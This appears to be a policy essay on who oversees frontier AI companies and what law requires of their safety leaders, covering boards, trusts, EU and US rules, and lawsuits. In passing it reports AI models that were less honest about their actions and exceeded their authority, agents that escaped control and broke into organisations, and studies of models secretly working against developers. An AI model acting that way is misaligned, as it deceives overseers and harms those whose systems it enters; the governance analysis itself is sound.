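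Shareholders had no formal vote in 2023, but a two-thirds majority of them can now remove a company director. They can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the equity, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If each share carried one vote, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take about 90% of the other shares and would be impossible without Microsoft's support. Investors therefore can't easily remove a cautious board, but they could remove a director if nearly all of them agreed.

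### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial stake in the company would choose most of its directors. The company's board selected the first five trustees in 2023. Anthropic says the existing trustees now choose new ones "in consultation with the company". Anthropic pays trustees only for their time and service.

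The four trustees are Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust and comes from global health; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. None is an AI researcher. The trust once had the kind of technical knowledge that OpenAI's committee has just acquired, because Christiano was one of the original five trustees.

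The trust was slow to use its power. It named its first director in May 2024 and its second a year later. In 2026, it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now formed a majority of the board. They hold four of the seven seats. The other three belong to Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, the president; and the investor Yasmin Razavi.

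The trustees can't dismiss Amodei or block a model themselves. They receive Risk Reports, give advice and choose directors. If the two Amodeis and Razavi opposed his removal, all four of the trust's appointees would have to vote for it. Those directors have duties to shareholders as well as to the mission, as Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, emphasised to Time magazine in 2024. Time inferred that they probably couldn't do anything as drastic as OpenAI's board had done. That may be too pessimistic, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and its directors could lawfully give the public interest great weight if they had properly considered shareholders' interests.

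Critics also object that shareholders could change the trust. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority could alter the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The shareholders who could do this include people the trust is supposed to restrain, although supporters can reasonably answer that an untested body needs some way to correct mistakes.

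Anthropic's IPO has probably made its founders' votes decisive, because a separate company they own was to have just over half the votes on most shareholder matters. If the old rule for changing the trust still applies and counts votes in the same way, outside investors couldn't weaken the trust without the founders, and the founders would need less support from other shareholders to weaken it themselves.

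### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google owns Google DeepMind, so Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and its parent company, Alphabet, can overrule or replace the laboratory's head. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years seeking more independence, including a legal structure closer to a nonprofit's, but that Google had ended the talks. Alphabet's directors can dismiss Pichai. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes and so have power over the board.

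Unlike Meta's chief executive, Google DeepMind's has a superior, Pichai, who could stop a reckless release. But Pichai could just as easily order a release that the laboratory thought unwise. He is responsible for Google's position against OpenAI and Anthropic, so there is no particular reason to expect him to be more cautious than DeepMind's chief executive.

At Meta, Zuckerberg is chair as well as chief executive. He owns around 13% of the shares but has roughly 60% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Meta's directors could in theory dismiss him, but he could then replace them. Outside shareholders have repeatedly proposed ending the extra votes and lost each time.

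SpaceX bought xAI in 2026, as *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* notes. Musk runs SpaceX and controls it through his votes, so he still has no superior. Regulators and courts can still restrain him and Zuckerberg, but their companies' directors can do little more than try to persuade them.

### Trusting one person

Toner argues that AI companies need checks that don't depend on trusting what their leaders say. In a January 2026 interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF (*Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*), she said that OpenAI's board had needed information from Altman to do its job and had stopped trusting him to provide it. She wants companies to disclose how they make decisions and what risks they see, and she wants independent auditors to test their systems and check whether the companies do what they claim.

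Her argument doesn't require Altman to be dishonest, because an honest chief executive can be mistaken, hear only good news from subordinates, or leave and hand his powers to someone else. Christiano takes a similar view from inside the SSC. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of such a catastrophe at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He argued that the world should judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

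The usual reply is that outside directors can't judge technical risk any better. They meet a few times a year, most have other jobs, and a director who doesn't understand an evaluation tends to accept the explanation of whoever ran it. OpenAI's SSC seems to have this problem despite Kolter's and Christiano's expertise. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the restructuring agreements require the company to provide the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that it was the company that "ensures safety".

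The reply is right about staff but less convincing about knowledge. OpenAI's 2023 board included Sutskever, one of the world's leading AI researchers, and still failed. It needed allies in the company and a case it could explain to them. In most disputes, directors have to find out whether the company's own experts object, why, and what the chief executive did about it, without having to assess a model from scratch. A director from banking or medicine can do that well if the experts can speak freely.

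None of these companies appears to give a safety leader both direct access to the board and protection for using it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest, but the officer and the chief executive report to the directors jointly, and no published rule stops the chief executive from replacing the officer. At OpenAI, the SSC can ask for information, but Jain has no published right to meet it without her managers or to keep her job if she does.

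Under OpenAI's agreements, the SSC could improve this fairly cheaply by asking for three or four technical staff of its own, whose pay and careers it would control. They could read each Capabilities Report when the Safety Advisory Group does and talk to the testers who wrote it. The directors would then hear about a dispute before the launch, and Jain wouldn't have to risk her job to tell them.

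## What does the law require of safety leadership?

The main laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to publish their own rules and follow them. None lets a safety leader veto a release or makes that person liable for a bad one, so safety leaders have only the authority their company chooses to give them. An EU code of practice comes closest to defining the job, by describing a senior executive who monitors risk and doesn't also run research or products. California protects safety staff from retaliation if they report certain dangers.

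### The EU code of practice

Article 55(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. Commitment 8 in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers who they should put in charge of this work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

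Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts and describes a model for assigning them. A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees the process. The executives who run research and products own the risk, because their work creates it. At least one other executive, who "must not also be responsible for the Signatory's core business activities" that produce the risk, supports and monitors them. Someone such as a head of internal audit assures the board that the system works. The arrangement is close to Jonas Schuett's three lines of defence, with the board's oversight added.

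A company that adopts the whole arrangement is presumed to have satisfied Measure 8.1. OpenAI couldn't get this presumption by naming Mia Glaese as the monitoring executive, because she also helps to lead research. Anthropic would have the same problem with Jared Kaplan, who is probably its Responsible Scaling Officer, because he is also chief science officer. Saachi Jain doesn't appear to run research, but she may be too junior to count as part of OpenAI's executive management. Neither company is necessarily in breach, because the code allows other arrangements that suit a company's structure.

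Under Measure 8.2, boards and senior managers must oversee whether these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code sets no minimum share of resources, but Jan Leike could have cited a rule like Measure 8.2 when his Superalignment team was short of computing power. Measure 8.3 concerns "a healthy risk culture". Its examples include giving risk staff enough independence to judge without bias, and not dismissing or demoting people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. A safety leader would find these hard to enforce because they are only examples.

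The code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the AI Act, as Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes. The Act is binding, and its rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026, as the start of enforcement, which can include recalling a model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At OpenAI's August 2026 revenue rate, 3% of a year's turnover would be about $1.2 billion. The European Commission can therefore take a model off the market, which no safety leader has the power to do, and a safety leader who warns of a breach can point to the risk of a large fine.

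### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025). Section 22757.12(a) requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Under paragraph (9), the framework must describe the company's approach to "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes".

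SB 53 has no other requirement about how a company organises its safety leadership. A company could comply by having a powerful safety officer, a committee, or a chief executive who decides alone. Paragraph (5) similarly requires the company to describe its approach to using outside assessors, but doesn't require it to commission an audit.

SB 53 requires a company to comply with its own framework, so it can give legal force to a veto that the company has already created. If a framework says that the chief executive and the safety officer must both approve any dangerous model, and the chief executive approves one alone, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty under section 22757.15. But this duty also gives companies a reason to keep their rules vague, because a vague rule is harder to break. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a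 justification within 30 days.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Legislators had reduced it from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. At its August 2026 rate, OpenAI earned $1 million in about 13 minutes. The publicity of a state lawsuit would probably worry a company more than the fine.

### Protection for employees who report dangers

SB 53 does more for safety leaders through its changes to California's Labor Code. Section 1107.1 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the AI law. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 casualties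 or $1 billion in damage, the same as in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

Employees can make such a report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has the power to investigate. The inclusion of managers matters for safety leaders because they give most of their warnings to their own managers.

Suppose Jain told Glaese in writing that a new model could help an amateur release a deadly pathogen, and OpenAI moved her to another job a month later. If she sued, she would first have to show that the warning probably contributed to the move. OpenAI would then have to meet a demanding standard, proving by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have moved her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court could block the move while the case continued. But OpenAI would have a good defence if it had planned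 the move as part of a reorganisation before she wrote her warning.

The law wouldn't help a safety leader if the company rejected her advice but kept her in her job. It also might not cover a less serious objection. Jain's public reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra were that it was less honest about its actions and exceeded its authority. She might have struggled to show that this posed a specific danger of mass casualties.

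Section 1107.1 also requires large developers to let safety staff report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must update the person who reported every month and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any the report accuses. This gives safety staff at OpenAI a legal route to the board that doesn't pass through Glaese. A quarterly schedule may be too slow to stop a launch, though, since even the slowdown of Astra lasted less than four weeks.

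The protection covers employees but not contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill. It also doesn't cover reports to journalists, outside researchers or assessors. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang over suspected leaks to an outside safety researcher. They therefore couldn't rely on section 1107.1 for any such disclosures, even if the information concerned a catastrophic risk.

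Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, which helps safety staff who work in Europe.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and amendments to it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act will take effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Davis Polk says the amendments brought it closer to SB 53. Large developers will have to publish frameworks that include details of their internal governance, and the state's attorney general will be able to enforce some of their duties.

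The New York State Senate's official text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has ten sections, numbered 1420 to 1429 of the General Business Law. None of the section headings refers to safety officers, audits or employees who report dangers. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects workers in any industry who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also covers independent contractors, so in that respect a contractor testing models is better protected in New York than in California.

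New York could also become stricter without a new law, because section 1429 allows officials to make further rules. The state plans to put its new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already requires the banks and insurers it supervises to appoint a chief information security officer. It isn't clear that the RAISE Act would let officials require AI developers to appoint someone to a similar role.

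### The White House accord and the embedded assessors

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an "Accord on Super Intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft did not sign. The signatories agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

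A board committee would add oversight at some of these companies, but it would have little independent power over Mark Zuckerberg at Meta or Elon Musk at xAI. An outside auditor could be more useful, because the auditor doesn't depend on the chief executive for promotion. But the company presumably chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again.

OpenAI said the embedded assessors it announced on November 16 supported its commitments under the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes each organisation's work. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training,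 mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish its findings. It therefore seems closer to a technical partner than an auditor.

Sydney Von Arx and other researchers objected that this fell well short of Sam Altman's September promise, particularly on access to staff and internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of an assessor's team. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI in another matter, but the article's account of the limits relies largely on the announcements.

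Apollo's terms could let OpenAI keep a safety leader's complaint out of Apollo's report. Zvi quotes a rule that Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had ignored a warning, and no document recorded it, OpenAI could block publication by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then say only that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

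OpenAI has legitimate reasons for some of these limits, since the assessors will see unreleased models, source code and training data that a rival could use. The arrangement, which gives Apollo's team four months, is also a big improvement on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Mother Jones reports that three researchers spent six days on site for that investigation and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or incomplete.

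The assessors can't stop a training run or a launch, but they can strengthen the position of someone inside the company who wants to stop one. A chief executive will find it harder to dismiss a warning from Jain if Apollo is about to publish a similar one.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, the day the company announced the assessors. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him calling the Hugging Face attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

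According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, Bonta's office also accuses OpenAI of misleading people by assuring the public that it ran its tests under strict controls, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The office counts at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents, and says the company hasn't answered detailed questions about them.

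The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers or seriously disturbs a community. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed reports on the break-in, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

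No court has yet tested the allegations. Other companies have had similar failures, as Pusateri says, and Anthropic's models also broke into real organisations during tests, but that wouldn't excuse OpenAI if it had misled the public about its own controls. The claim about culture will be harder to prove than the claim about particular statements, because managers can sincerely value safety and still underestimate a model.

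Even before a verdict, the case could change how OpenAI treats its safety staff. Bonta says the company "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. To prove it, his lawyers will want to know who warned whom, and when. A safety leader's written objection could become important evidence, so executives will have more reason to take one seriously, but also more reason to ask for objections by phone to avoid a written record.

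Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company, but none of their executives. Florida's lawsuit, announced on June 1, 2026, also names Altman, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The state accuses OpenAI of releasing a harmful ChatGPT and failing to warn users. It seeks to hold Altman, who had the final say, personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct" as founder and chief executive.

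### Veto, liability and dismissal

The table covers what each instrument gives a safety leader, as distinct from the company or its chief executive.

| Instrument | Veto over a release | Personal liability | Protection from dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | No | No; fines fall on the company | Weak: non-retaliation is an example of good culture |
| SB 53 | No, unless the company's own framework creates one | No; penalties fall on the company | Yes, against retaliation for certain reports |
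| RAISE Act | No sign of one | No sign of it | No sign of it; the state's general labour law applies |
| White House accord | None reported | None; unenforceable | None reported |
| Embedded assessors | No | No | No |

### Should AI companies have something like Britain's Senior Managers Regime?

British banks work under a stricter system. The parliamentary commission that criticised their three lines of defence in 2013 also found that senior bankers had escaped responsibility for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or blaming committee decisions. The new regime it recommended has applied to banks since March 2016.

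Under the Senior Managers Regime, a bank needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a top post, such as chief executive or chief risk officer. Each of these managers has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can fine or ban the manager, but they must prove that he or she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Making a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail is a separate criminal offence, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

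An AI company might face a case similar to that of Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB. In 2018, TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023, a regulator fined Abarca £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure the bank's main supplier was ready. The regulator didn't have to show that he wanted the system to fail or knew it would.

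The best reason to copy the British regime is that it would identify who accepts a risk. OpenAI's rules let the chief executive pass a release decision to someone else without telling the public. Under a British-style regime, a regulator would know in advance whose decision it was and could later ask what that person had read and whom they had consulted. The regime would also have made it difficult for OpenAI to leave its Head of Preparedness post empty for ten months. British banks have generally had 12 weeks to cover an unexpected absence in such a post before needing approval for a replacement.

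One objection to applying the British banking regime to AI companies is that nobody knows what "reasonable steps" would be for a frontier model. A bank's risk officer can point to established rules on capital and lending, whereas AI companies disagree about which tests to run. A regulator would also need technical experts to judge the companies' decisions, and would have to compete with those companies to hire them. The British government itself came to see the regime as too burdensome and in 2025 proposed halving its administrative work. Fines have been rare, so it is hard to tell how much the threat of one changes what bankers do.

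Liability could also fall on the wrong person. If a law made Jain answerable for Astra while Altman could still overrule her, he would have someone to blame and she would have a good reason to resign. Candidates cautious enough to do the job well might refuse it, leaving it to people who worry less. A chief executive who decides whether to accept residual risk should carry the main liability for accepting it. A safety leader should answer only for what they control, such as whether the tests were run honestly and the warnings were complete.

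Bank law has a simpler protection worth copying first. Under Article 76(5) of the EU's 2013 directive on bank capital, which Britain adopted as a member, a bank can't remove its head of risk without the prior approval of the board in its supervisory role. The head of risk must also be able to go directly to the board when necessary. A similar rule for AI companies wouldn't require agreement on how to measure a dangerous model, and it would protect even safety leaders who had never made a report that qualified under SB 53.
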